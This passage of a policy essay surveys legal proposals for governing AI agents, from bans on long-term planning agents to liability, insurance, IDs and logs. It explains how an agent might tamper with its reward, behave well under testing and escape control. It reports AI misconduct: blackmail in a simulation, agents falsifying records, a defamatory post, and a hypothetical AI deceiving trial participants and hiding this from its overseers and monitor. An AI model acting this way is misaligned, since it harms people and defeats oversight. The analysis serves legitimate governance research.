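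Rathbun's operator does not seem to have wanted money from the attack. A cryptocurrency bearing the agent's name appeared within two hours of the story spreading, but Shambaugh thinks outsiders probably created it. Even a small expected penalty might persuade someone running an agent out of curiosity to supervise it, if they saw the danger. If the operator had put the chance of a defamatory post at 1%, and the chance of being caught at 0.3%, a $50,000 penalty would have meant an expected loss of $1.50. Publicity about such cases could raise people's estimates of the chance of a defamatory post, even if the police never get better at catching operators. Calo expects the publicity to matter in court as well, because showing that somebody could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

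## The proposal to control the building of long-term planning agents

If the police catch only a few computer criminals in every thousand, the law might do better to stop people from building the most dangerous agents. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, proposed this. Yoshua Bengio, who also defended SB 1047, was one of the five authors, but the proposal is stricter than the bill. SB 1047 would have let a developer publish a model that did well enough in tests. The *Science* proposal would forbid developers to build certain agents until scientists know how to make them safe, on the ground that no test could show that they are safe.

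### What counts as a long-term planning agent

The lead author, Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the idea in September 2024 on the Center for AI Policy's podcast. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long period. His central example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives numerical rewards for its actions and learns to act in ways that increase those rewards.

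A bounded agent can meet this definition. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. That goal has a target and a deadline, but the agent still has to plan months ahead. The agent in the running example has no target or deadline, so it also meets the definition, provided it plans ahead rather than just moving from one task to the next.

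### Why a test could not clear such an agent

Cohen's argument starts with how the agent receives its reward, which might be through a person pressing a key or a program writing a number to a file. The agent can raise its reward by doing the task better, or by taking control of the key or the file and setting the reward to the maximum. It then only has to keep people from switching it off or changing the reward back. Because the chance of interruption never quite reaches zero, the agent always has a use for more resources.

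A simplified calculation with invented figures shows why the length of the plan matters. Suppose the reward is at most 1 per step and the agent runs for *T* steps. Honest work earns *r* per step. Taking control uses up *c* steps that earn nothing and succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, people switch the agent off and it gets nothing. Taking control then brings more reward than honest work when

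*p*(*T* − *c*) > *rT*.

If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 100, an agent that runs for 110 steps can get 66 by working and at most 10 by taking control, so it works. Over 10,000 steps, taking control is better if its chance of success exceeds about 61%. A weak agent has only a small chance of success, so it does better by working honestly however long it runs. Good behaviour by weak agents is therefore poor evidence of how strong agents will behave.

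The same inequality explains the problem with tests. During a test, people are watching and can switch the agent off, so *p* is low and a capable agent gains by behaving well. Once it is in use, *p* may be much higher. If the agent can tell the two situations apart, it passes the test whether or not it is safe. Testers could try to deceive it about which situation it is in, and Cohen expects this to work for a while. He thinks researchers could publish hundreds of papers on the method, and none would apply to the first agent that recognises the deception.

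Testers could instead give the agent a real opportunity to escape. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Cohen was a fellow, describes the dilemma of how to find out whether a system would evade human control without giving it the chance.

Punishment afterwards would not help if the agent succeeded. Cohen thinks an agent with enough power to protect its reward would probably cause human extinction as a side effect, which would leave no one to enforce the law. This part of the argument is hard to dispute, but it applies only to harm on that scale. Punishment for an ordinary fraud is unlikely but still possible.

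Cohen has also designed an agent that would have no reason to escape. It is sealed in a room with one person and pursues only the reward it can earn before the door opens, so it gains nothing by affecting the outside world. He admits that such an agent could not interact quickly with the wider economy. It would therefore be no use to an operator who wants to make money from strangers.

### How much of this has happened

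The claim that an agent gains by seizing its reward is mainly theoretical. It assumes that the agent forms theories about the world at least as well as people do, and that it seeks information whenever the expected gain outweighs the loss. The agent must also consider tampering a possible source of reward and be able to experiment with it at little loss, and a takeover must be possible. Under these conditions, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), tampering with the reward and then preserving itself is provably the best strategy for an agent that maximizes reward. But the proof doesn't show how closely any real system follows that strategy. The observed case the paper cites is a model that tried to tamper with its reward and failed.

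Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more suggestive. In the simulation described earlier, Claude blackmailed fictional managers, which looks like self-preservation but doesn't show that Claude was maximizing a reward. Some of OpenAI's agents also falsified their own records in July 2026.

Yet those agents misbehaved while OpenAI was testing them, whereas the theory predicts that a capable agent would have waited until the tests were over. The tests revealed this behavior, but a company outside them suffered a break-in in the process. This is the other half of the dilemma, in which testers learn what an agent will do by letting it do harm. The argument for a ban depends heavily on agents passing safety tests in order to misbehave later, and none of these cases shows that.

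A sceptic can go further and say that current agents are not reward maximizers in Cohen's sense. Cohen partly agrees. In the interview he called language models an "unholy hybrid" that owes most of its strength to imitating human text, with some weak reinforcement learning on top. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, including for open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, so this description may be out of date. Cohen's answer to the sceptic is that the ban would cover only agents able to escape control, and that nobody knows how to make such an agent safe. Bengio and colleagues likewise invoke the precautionary principle, the idea that people should not experiment when the danger is extreme and its probability unknown. This justifies a ban only if the category is narrow enough that the ban doesn't forbid much harmless work.

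### What the law would forbid

The central rule, quoted by CHAI, is that "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents). Regulators would first list the abilities that would let an agent escape human control and take over infrastructure. They would then estimate the resources and kind of training needed to produce them. An agent would count as dangerously capable if its developer had trained it with enough resources that it might have these abilities. Officials wouldn't have to prove that the agent had them, and the developer couldn't use good test results to contest the classification.

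Cohen suggests computing power as a rough measure of those resources but doesn't settle on a figure, mentioning 10 to the power of "20 something", or perhaps "30 something". Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta published in 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. A threshold of 10²⁵ would therefore cover a model that anyone can already download, while one of 10³⁰ would permit training runs 25,000 times as large as Llama's.

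Cohen and colleagues would back up the ban with mandatory reports and controls on production, so that regulators could discover an unlawful project before anyone finished it. The controls would apply to the resources needed to build such agents, of which chips and computing time are the easiest to count. A large trained model is arguably another such resource, because developers can build an agent from it and save most of the cost.

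The law would have to penalise the unreported or forbidden building of these agents, since waiting until they caused harm would defeat its purpose. Penalties could work well against a company, which has assets, named managers and a data centre that an inspector can visit. A private operator would have little more to fear from this law than from a law against fraud.

### Whether the definition covers too much

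On its own, the definition covers much ordinary software. A program that schedules repairs to a power grid over ten years compares plans by how well they serve a long-term goal, and so does one that invests for a pension fund. The capability threshold would exempt both, because building them takes far less computing power than building a large language model.

Cohen would also exempt systems that purely imitate people. He thinks such a system, however good at imitation, would choose actions only about as competent as a human's. It might do enormous calculations to predict the next word of somebody's essay, but it would still produce an ordinary essay.

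The ban would still cover some large systems that are trained to plan but are safe. Cohen accepts this, and says that some long-term planning agents could in theory be "not only benign but magnificent". He would relax the rules as research showed more clearly which designs are dangerous, but he doesn't expect a precise boundary soon and thinks governments can't wait for one. This position is consistent for someone who believes that allowing one dangerous system could kill everyone. Someone who thinks that danger is much less likely will see a ban with no end date that could deprive medicine or engineering of some of its best tools.

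### When the operator adds the goal

The proposal is simplest to apply when one company both trains an agent for a long-term goal and runs it. With open weights, a developer may publish an ordinary language model that answers questions and follows instructions, and a different operator may download it and supply the goal.

In the running example, the operator types the goal as an instruction. A more ambitious operator could retrain the model, using income as the reward. Cohen thinks it plausible that someone could take a model that only imitates people, retrain it for another objective and bring out abilities it had never shown, though he is unsure how easy this would be.

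Who would then have broken the law depends on whether the published model counts as one of the controlled resources.

| How the operator adds the goal | If capable published models are controlled | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains the model to maximize income | The rule falls on the developer, before release | The operator has built the agent and is responsible |
| Types the goal as an instruction | The rule falls on the developer, before release | The operator is responsible if assembling an agent counts as building one; otherwise nobody is |
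| Does either with a model below the threshold | Nobody is responsible | Nobody is responsible |

In the middle column, the proposal becomes a rule on release, which a developer abroad could ignore. Cohen seems willing to accept such a rule. Discussing SB 1047, he said that a developer should keep a model closed if publishing it carries a substantial risk of critical harm. Academics like open models because they can study them, but he compares publishing a dangerous one to releasing a pathogen so that scientists can see what it does, when they could learn much of this in a laboratory.

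In the right-hand column, the proposal is mostly a rule on use. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that the law should stop people from running sufficiently powerful planning algorithms, which would cover an operator who trains nothing. One advantage of such a ban over fraud law is that prosecutors wouldn't need to prove that the operator meant to deceive anyone, because the instruction found on the laptop would be evidence of the offence, although the police would still have to find the laptop.

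Retraining would be nearly as hard to detect. If it took the same share of the original training computation as Dolphin, the altered version of Qwen, retraining Llama would need roughly 10²² operations, well below the figure at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. Training a model to plan for months may take much more computation than changing which questions it answers. A threshold that counted only the operator's own computation would not cover such retraining, so it would have to include the original training too. But then a hobbyist who made a small change could count as the builder of a dangerously capable agent.

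Gardhouse and colleagues call this division of work the problem of many hands. They argue that requiring providers to disclose information doesn't solve it, and that rules built around a particular model or system will probably miss risks that arise only in deployment. They are criticizing the European Union's Act, but their criticism also applies to a ban on building agents if the last step happens in somebody's home. Noam Kolt co-wrote both papers.

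The ban is meant for the most capable models, which are easier to police because an operator would probably have to rent the computing power to run them. The agent in the running example can use a much weaker model, which would fall below any threshold Cohen is likely to want. His proposal might prevent a takeover, but it would not protect the people who receive the false invoices.

### Whether anyone could verify a ban

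A government can check compliance with a domestic ban on large training runs by inspecting data centres and the companies that own them. Cohen suggests denying other countries the necessary hardware or signing treaties with them that include ways to verify compliance. He regards export controls as a useful interim step where diplomacy looks unlikely to work.

Inspecting hardware doesn't settle what the hardware may be used for. *AI 2040*, a critique of a plan under which two countries could each destroy the other's computing capacity, criticizes the plan for explaining how national regulators would bind companies but not how the countries would agree on what those regulators should prohibit. A treaty on planning agents would face this difficulty at once, because inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can determine whether a program running on them is imitating people or pursuing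 a goal.

Open weights also make the proposal harder to enforce. Inspectors can detect a training run because it is big, but once a developer has published the resulting model, anyone can add a goal to it with far less equipment. The parties to a treaty that limits training but permits publication would therefore have to prevent anyone from training a capable model, or persuade every country that trains one to keep it closed.

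### Limiting autonomy instead

Some researchers would regulate what an agent may do without human approval, however it was trained. Osogami agrees that sufficiently dangerous agents threaten human survival, but thinks training compute is a poor way to identify them. Much of an agent's reasoning ability comes from the computing power it uses while running, for example to try out many possible plans before choosing one, so a modest model might plan well if it had enough time.

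This second kind of computing power is hard to measure. Agents can store the results of one calculation and use them in another, so it is unclear where a single run ends. Several people may also run copies of the same agent without knowing of each other, which raises the chance that one copy finds a dangerous shortcut.

Osogami therefore proposes limiting the number of actions an agent may take in a row. If experience shows that sequences of 20 actions carry very little risk, regulators might allow 21, and allow 22 only after seeing how that went. One advantage is that the rule ignores the size of the model, so it could apply to an agent on a laptop. But an agent can send a false invoice in very few steps. The rule also depends on the human paying attention at each pause. MJ Rathbun's operator was available but told the agent not to ask. The operator could also delete the software that counts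 the actions, since it would run on the operator's own machine.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) divides agents into five levels. At the first level, a program displays what the model writes. At the second, the model's answer determines the program's next step, and at the third, the model chooses which tool to use and how. At the fourth, the model also decides whether to continue, though people still determine which tools exist. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own new code, beyond any limits people set in advance.

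Mitchell and colleagues review the benefits and risks at each level of autonomy, from accuracy and privacy to physical safety, and find that the risks to people grow as users give up control. They see no clear benefit that would justify full autonomy. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake only by checking other warning systems. They acknowledge that some researchers hope full autonomy will help explain human intelligence or solve problems such as climate change, but they would rather pursue those aims with agents that people can still stop.

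Mitchell and colleagues' line is easier to draw than Cohen's, because an expert can often see from an agent's code whether it is allowed to write and run programs. It also covers agents that are far from able to take over the world. But an agent with a fixed set of tools for browsing, email and payments falls below the line, at the fourth level, and could still commit the whole fraud in the running example. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent connected to a bank account could empty it. They want human oversight and reliable ways to override such agents, and these measures would help an operator who uses them.

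Mitchell and colleagues, who all worked at Hugging Face, a distributor of open models, attribute the danger to the software around a model, since the same weights can run inside a harmless text tool or a fully autonomous agent. Howard and Ng made much the same observation to argue against restricting models, whereas Mitchell and colleagues use it to argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

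This proposal would cover programmers who publish the software that turns a model into an agent, whom most proposals overlook. The makers of OpenClaw, for example, were easier to find than the person who used it to run MJ Rathbun. A rule could require such software to ask for approval by default, which would restrain careless operators, though anyone could remove that step from a free program. A ban on publishing the software would be harder to defend in an American court than a ban on publishing weights, because the software is source code, which the court in *Junger* held to be protected.

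## Proposals to make the operators of agents answerable

A ban on building dangerous agents would not protect the victims in the running example, who depend on laws about use. Those laws have a gap because most serious crimes require intent or at least recklessness, and many civil claims fail if the defendant could not have foreseen the harm. A court can't convict a program, and the operator asked the agent only for money, so the victims may have lost $1 million to a fraud that no human intended.

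Some scholars would make the agent itself a legal person. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), considers this neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, she writes, the law has given legal personality to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) also do without personhood, proposing factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Somebody must still answer for that conduct, and most reform proposals are about who and on what terms.

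### Judging operators by what a careful person would do

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would close the gap by making the operator's actual intentions matter much less. They point out that the law already does this in two ways. It sometimes ascribes intentions to people, so that someone who acts knowing that the act is substantially certain to injure somebody counts as having intended the injury. It also measures conduct against an objective standard, which is why a careless driver is liable even if he meant no harm. They would apply both methods to AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use it.

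An operator could then be liable for supervising the agent carelessly, or for what it does on their behalf, much as an employer is liable for an employee's actions. Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human with a program. Contract law has already moved in this direction. Under a Connecticut statute they cite, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing.

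The victims' choice of claim matters because they lost only money. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) note in *Law-Following AI* that American negligence law imposes no general duty to avoid accidentally causing purely financial loss. A claim for careless supervision might fail for that reason, but a claim for deceit would not. The victims would therefore do better if the court attributed the deception to the agent and held the operator liable as if it were the agent's employer. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could instead extend negligence to financial loss when an agent has acted unlawfully.

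The operator might also say that nobody could have predicted this chain of events. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injuries caused by autonomous agents, argues that developers who make this excuse shift responsibility to the wrong place. The excuse seems weak for an operator too. Nobody could have predicted the wording of the invoices, but a reasonable person could have foreseen that a program told to make money without limit might lie to get it, especially after incidents such as MJ Rathbun's attack on a programmer.

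Ayres and Balkin's argument works less well for criminal punishment. As they explain, the law often requires a guilty state of mind in order to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making threats online had some awareness that others would find his messages threatening. Otherwise, people might hold back lawful speech for fear of prosecution. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect, but the operator does, and the operator would be the one imprisoned. Their argument therefore supports making a careless operator financially liable much more strongly than it supports imprisonment, although prison is the penalty most likely to deter somebody with little money. A legislature could get around this by defining an offence that the operator commits knowingly, such as letting an agent send invoices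 that no human has reviewed.

### Strict liability and insurance

Even under an objective standard, victims have to show what a careful operator would have done differently. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, law professor Gabriel Weil's summary of his longer article, argues that this is hard because courts don't currently count leaving the system switched off as a reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, whoever runs the agent pays for the harm it does, however careful they were.

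Weil finds a precedent in the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, which covers uncommon activities that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care. He thinks courts could apply it to companies that train and deploy unpredictable AI systems. The rule would not cover a sales agent on a home computer, because the harm is financial and such agents may soon be common. A legislature would therefore have to write a new rule for operators.

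Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that strict liability is easier to apply than negligence because judges don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a technical field. Strict liability also encourages precautions that nobody yet considers standard. An operator who reviews a sensible sample of invoices may have done enough to avoid a finding of negligence, but strict liability gives that operator reason to consider how long the agent should run and how many strangers it should contact as well. The operator might then decide to run a bounded agent instead.

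The main objection, from Geistfeld (2026) in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, is that strict liability for enterprises could make insuring against injury much more expensive for the people it is meant to protect, and leave them worse off unless the gain in safety outweighs the added cost. This worry is reasonable where customers pay for a company's insurance through its prices. It seems less serious where the victim was never a customer, such as someone who receives a false invoice from a stranger.

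Strict liability does not ensure that a defendant can pay damages, so Weil would also require AI companies to carry insurance, with more coverage for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A company that could not get insurance or raise enough capital from investors could not deploy its system. The insurer would therefore act as a private regulator before any harm occurred, and Weil accepts that this makes the proposal a hybrid of liability and regulation.

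Lawmakers could extend the duty to carry insurance to operators, as they do to drivers. Suppose again that one money-making agent in ten defrauds people, and that each one that does causes $1 million in losses. An insurer would expect to pay out an average of $100,000 per agent and would have to charge at least that much, which is ten times what the operator hopes to make. The operator would probably give up the plan or ask for a quote on a bounded agent. If that agent could take no more than $500 in total, the expected payout would be at most $50.

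That calculation assumes the victims can find the policy. If they trace only 2% of operators, the insurer expects to pay $2,000 per agent, and the operator can afford the premium and still make a profit. The premium therefore reflects only the harm that somebody can trace to an operator. Many policies also exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and an operator who means to stay hidden is unlikely to buy one.

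### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

Some harms would be too large for any insurer or company to pay for, and the worst might leave no working court to award damages. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying a system like this carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

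0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Each participant would receive a hundredth of this, $20 million, on top of the $100,000. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil suggests putting part of such awards into an AI safety fund.

A company that expects to pay $2 billion for taking the risk has a reason to spend up to $2 billion to remove it. But $2 billion is the right award only if every such deployment leads to a lawsuit. If one in ten does, the company expects to pay only $200 million, and the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect. Weil acknowledges that his scheme works poorly if the small accidents that lead to lawsuits are rare. A company might also learn to prevent small accidents without making the large one any less likely, so he wants the award to depend on whether the same precautions would reduce both.

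The scheme also needs a defendant who can pay. A possible $2 billion judgment gives a company worth $50 billion a strong reason to do more testing. A company worth $500 million would be bankrupt after paying a quarter of that, so the remaining $1.5 billion adds no deterrence. The operator in the running example owns $50,000 and can't pay even the ordinary damages, so a punitive award would change nothing. If the agent runs on a small model, there may also be no realistic risk of catastrophe to charge the operator for.

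American law would have to change considerably to allow this. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards that are a high multiple of the actual harm. In Weil's example the multiple is 200. He also knows of no precedent for basing an award on harm that never happened, and thinks legislation is the likelier route. The caps on damages that a16z wants lawmakers to consider would prevent the scheme. Nobody can say with much confidence that a risk was 0.2% and not 0.02%, and the lower figure would reduce the award to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate earlier, before a failure has given them any evidence. He was still presenting the scheme as a proposal in February 2026, in a talk listed by Harvard (2026).

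Weil wants liability at the centre of AI law, but he doesn't think it can address every harm that follows from publishing weights. If terrorists built a weapon with a modified version of an open model, he thinks a court could plausibly hold its developer liable. But no court would hold the developer liable if the release merely helped rivals catch up and another company then became careless under the competition. He concludes that some direct regulation of open releases may be justified.

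### Number plates and logs

None of these rules helps a victim who can't identify the defendant. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes systems that link an agent to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to a driver. Somebody checks the person's identity, then attaches it to the agent or its actions. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action, or confirm only that a real person is responsible.

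*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an ID that an agent might carry. It would consist of a unique code and attached information, such as the agent's past incidents, its safety certificates and which other agent created it. Each running copy would have its own ID, because two copies of the same model can behave very differently under different instructions.

A website could use the ID to check an agent before dealing with it, limit how many requests it makes, or refuse it. Today a website can cancel a misbehaving agent's access, but the agent can move to another site that has no record of it. With an ID, several sites could report the same agent to the company hosting it, which could switch it off.

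The ID would also help victims and the police. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that sets up several others, through different companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each caller's ID, and each ID points back to the first agent. When victims complain, the police can connect the calls, get a warrant for the hosting companies' records and find the user. Chan and colleagues say that the police might manage the same by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. That would still help with many small frauds, which the police often lack the time to connect.

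Criminals could forge an ID or borrow somebody else's, which might put an innocent person under suspicion. Digital signatures make forgery harder but don't prevent lending, just as checking identity cards doesn't stop an adult from buying alcohol for a teenager. Chan and colleagues therefore say that an ID should not be the only evidence against anyone.

They leave open how IDs would work for agents that people run themselves. One model they mention is Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues the certificates browsers use to check websites. A similar service would make IDs easy for hobbyists to get, but Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address, not who the applicant is. An ID issued this way would let websites recognise a dishonest agent when it returned, but would not identify its operator to the police.

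*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an earlier paper by Chan and others, proposes that the companies that host agents, and the services that agents use, log some of the agents' inputs and outputs. Besides showing who was responsible, these logs could reveal whether the operator asked for the fraud, ignored a warning or never looked, which a court needs to know when intent is in doubt. The hosting company can see everything an agent does, while a service sees only the agent's dealings with it. The paper also warns that such logs threaten users' privacy.

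When an agent runs on a private machine, the operator has the fullest log. A law could require operators to keep this log and let courts assume that a deleted log contained evidence against the operator. This would give a known operator a good reason to keep records, but courts could not apply the assumption to an unknown operator.

The European Union has put part of this idea into law. Once the postponed high-risk rules apply, Article 26 of its AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. This duty probably would not apply to the operator in Lyon.

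### Agents that refuse to break the law

O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent the fraud by having agents obey their users only within the law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating statutes into code, which worked badly because so much law depends on interpretation. O'Keefe and colleagues think this translation is no longer necessary because language models can read laws and reason about them. AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law.

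A law-following agent told to earn as much as it can would look for customers but refuse to invent a debt. The gap in intent would then matter less, because there would be no fraud. The operator would not need to know about the rule, buy insurance or supervise the agent well.

O'Keefe and colleagues list possible duties for people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents. For example, a developer might have to take reasonable care that an agent follows the law, and a user might be liable for knowingly using one that doesn't. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that penalties imposed after harm occurs are enough, partly for Shavell's reasons and partly because it can be hard to prove what caused the harm. They most strongly favor tests before deployment for agents in government, where officials often have immunity from lawsuits. They are uncertain what the law should require in advance for private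 agents.

Open weights make this uncertainty harder to resolve. A model learns to follow the law through training, and someone with the weights can train that behavior away, as people already do with refusals. A certificate for the original model would not be reliable evidence of how the altered copy behaves. The duties O'Keefe and colleagues list also include a ban on knowingly possessing an agent that doesn't follow the law. The ban would cover the altered copy, but police would find that copy no more easily than an adapted image model kept at home. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that strict limits on possession could threaten personal liberty and create new risks.

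They also suggest chips that run an agent only if somebody has certified it, much as an iPhone lets Apple control which apps its owner can install. This could work in data centres. On home computers, it would restrict what everyone can run, would not affect computers already sold, and would require the chip to distinguish agents from other programs.

Developers could try to bind operators by contract instead. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. More than 60% had permissive open-source licences, which leave little room for such restrictions. Chae and colleagues recommend licences written for open-weight models and clearer information about where each model came from.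 These changes would help a company choose a model but would not stop someone who ignores the licence.

Another suggestion, from O'Keefe and colleagues, would let a victim cancel a bad contract that a law-breaking agent tricked them into. This needs no control over the weights. It would protect a victim who has not yet paid, even if the operator is never identified, but one who has paid would still have to find someone to return the money.

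### Three operators

Each proposal works differently for a company with substantial assets, a careless hobbyist who uses his own name, and an anonymous person on a private machine.

| Proposal | Company | Careless hobbyist | Anonymous operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective standard of care | Pays, and has reason to supervise | Liable despite good intentions, up to what he owns | Nobody to sue |
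| Strict liability | Also has reason to limit what agents do | Same, up to what he owns | Nobody to sue |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer checks the system first | Victims get paid, if he buys it | Does not buy it |
| Punitive damages for catastrophic risk | Strong, if it can pay | Adds nothing once he has lost everything | Nobody to sue |
| Identifiers | Victims find it sooner | Victims find him sooner | Leaves the ID out, or borrows one |
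| Logs | Show what managers knew | Show what he asked for, if he kept them | Deletes them |
| Law-following model | Likely to keep the safeguard | May prevent the fraud altogether | Can download an altered copy |

Strict liability would affect a company, a hobbyist and an anonymous operator very differently. Suppose each runs an agent with a one-in-ten chance of causing $1 million in fraud losses. Victims always find the company, which can pay in full. They find the hobbyist half the time and the anonymous operator 0.3% of the time, which is Third Way's estimate for reported computer crimes. The hobbyist and the anonymous operator each have $50,000 in assets.

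| | Expected cost to the operator |
|---|---|
| Company | 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000 |
| Hobbyist | 0.1 × 0.5 × $50,000 = $2,500 |
| Anonymous operator | 0.1 × 0.003 × $50,000 = $15 |

If reviewing the invoices costs $1,000 worth of time and prevents the fraud, the company and the hobbyist will do it and the anonymous operator won't. The reforms make the most difference to the hobbyist, because under a law that requires intent he expects to pay nothing and has no financial reason to review them either. He is careless, not dishonest, and an expected payment of $2,500 is enough to persuade him if he knows about the rule. But that is still far below the $100,000 of expected harm, so he would skip a $5,000 precaution even though it was well worth taking. Insurance would correct this if he bought it.

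The law-following model would most help an operator who has never heard of these rules, since he would probably download the standard version and not modify it. Opponents of regulating development have no reason to object if developers provide such models voluntarily, but if the law has to require them, the best protection against careless use is a duty on developers, which is the kind of regulation they oppose.

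Supporters of use-based regulation can reply that the law doesn't need to catch the anonymous operator if services refuse to deal with unidentified agents. An agent that can't open an email account, list a product or receive a payment can't earn money, however well its operator hides. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly propose that government agents refuse to deal with other agents that can't show they follow the law. Refusing unidentified agents is the most promising answer to anonymous operators, because services can do it without finding anybody. It would work best at banks, which already check their customers' identities, but even there an agent could use an account that somebody had lent or sold. Elsewhere the agent could pretend to be human, and a service that wanted to exclude it would have to ask human customers for proof of identity too. One careless service might also be enough to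 let it in. Chan and colleagues, who support IDs, still want services to admit agents without them, and would limit strict requirements to activities such as large payments and contact with people. Thousands of $3 payments could each fall below any threshold for a large payment, so much would depend on whether email and telephone companies also asked for an ID.
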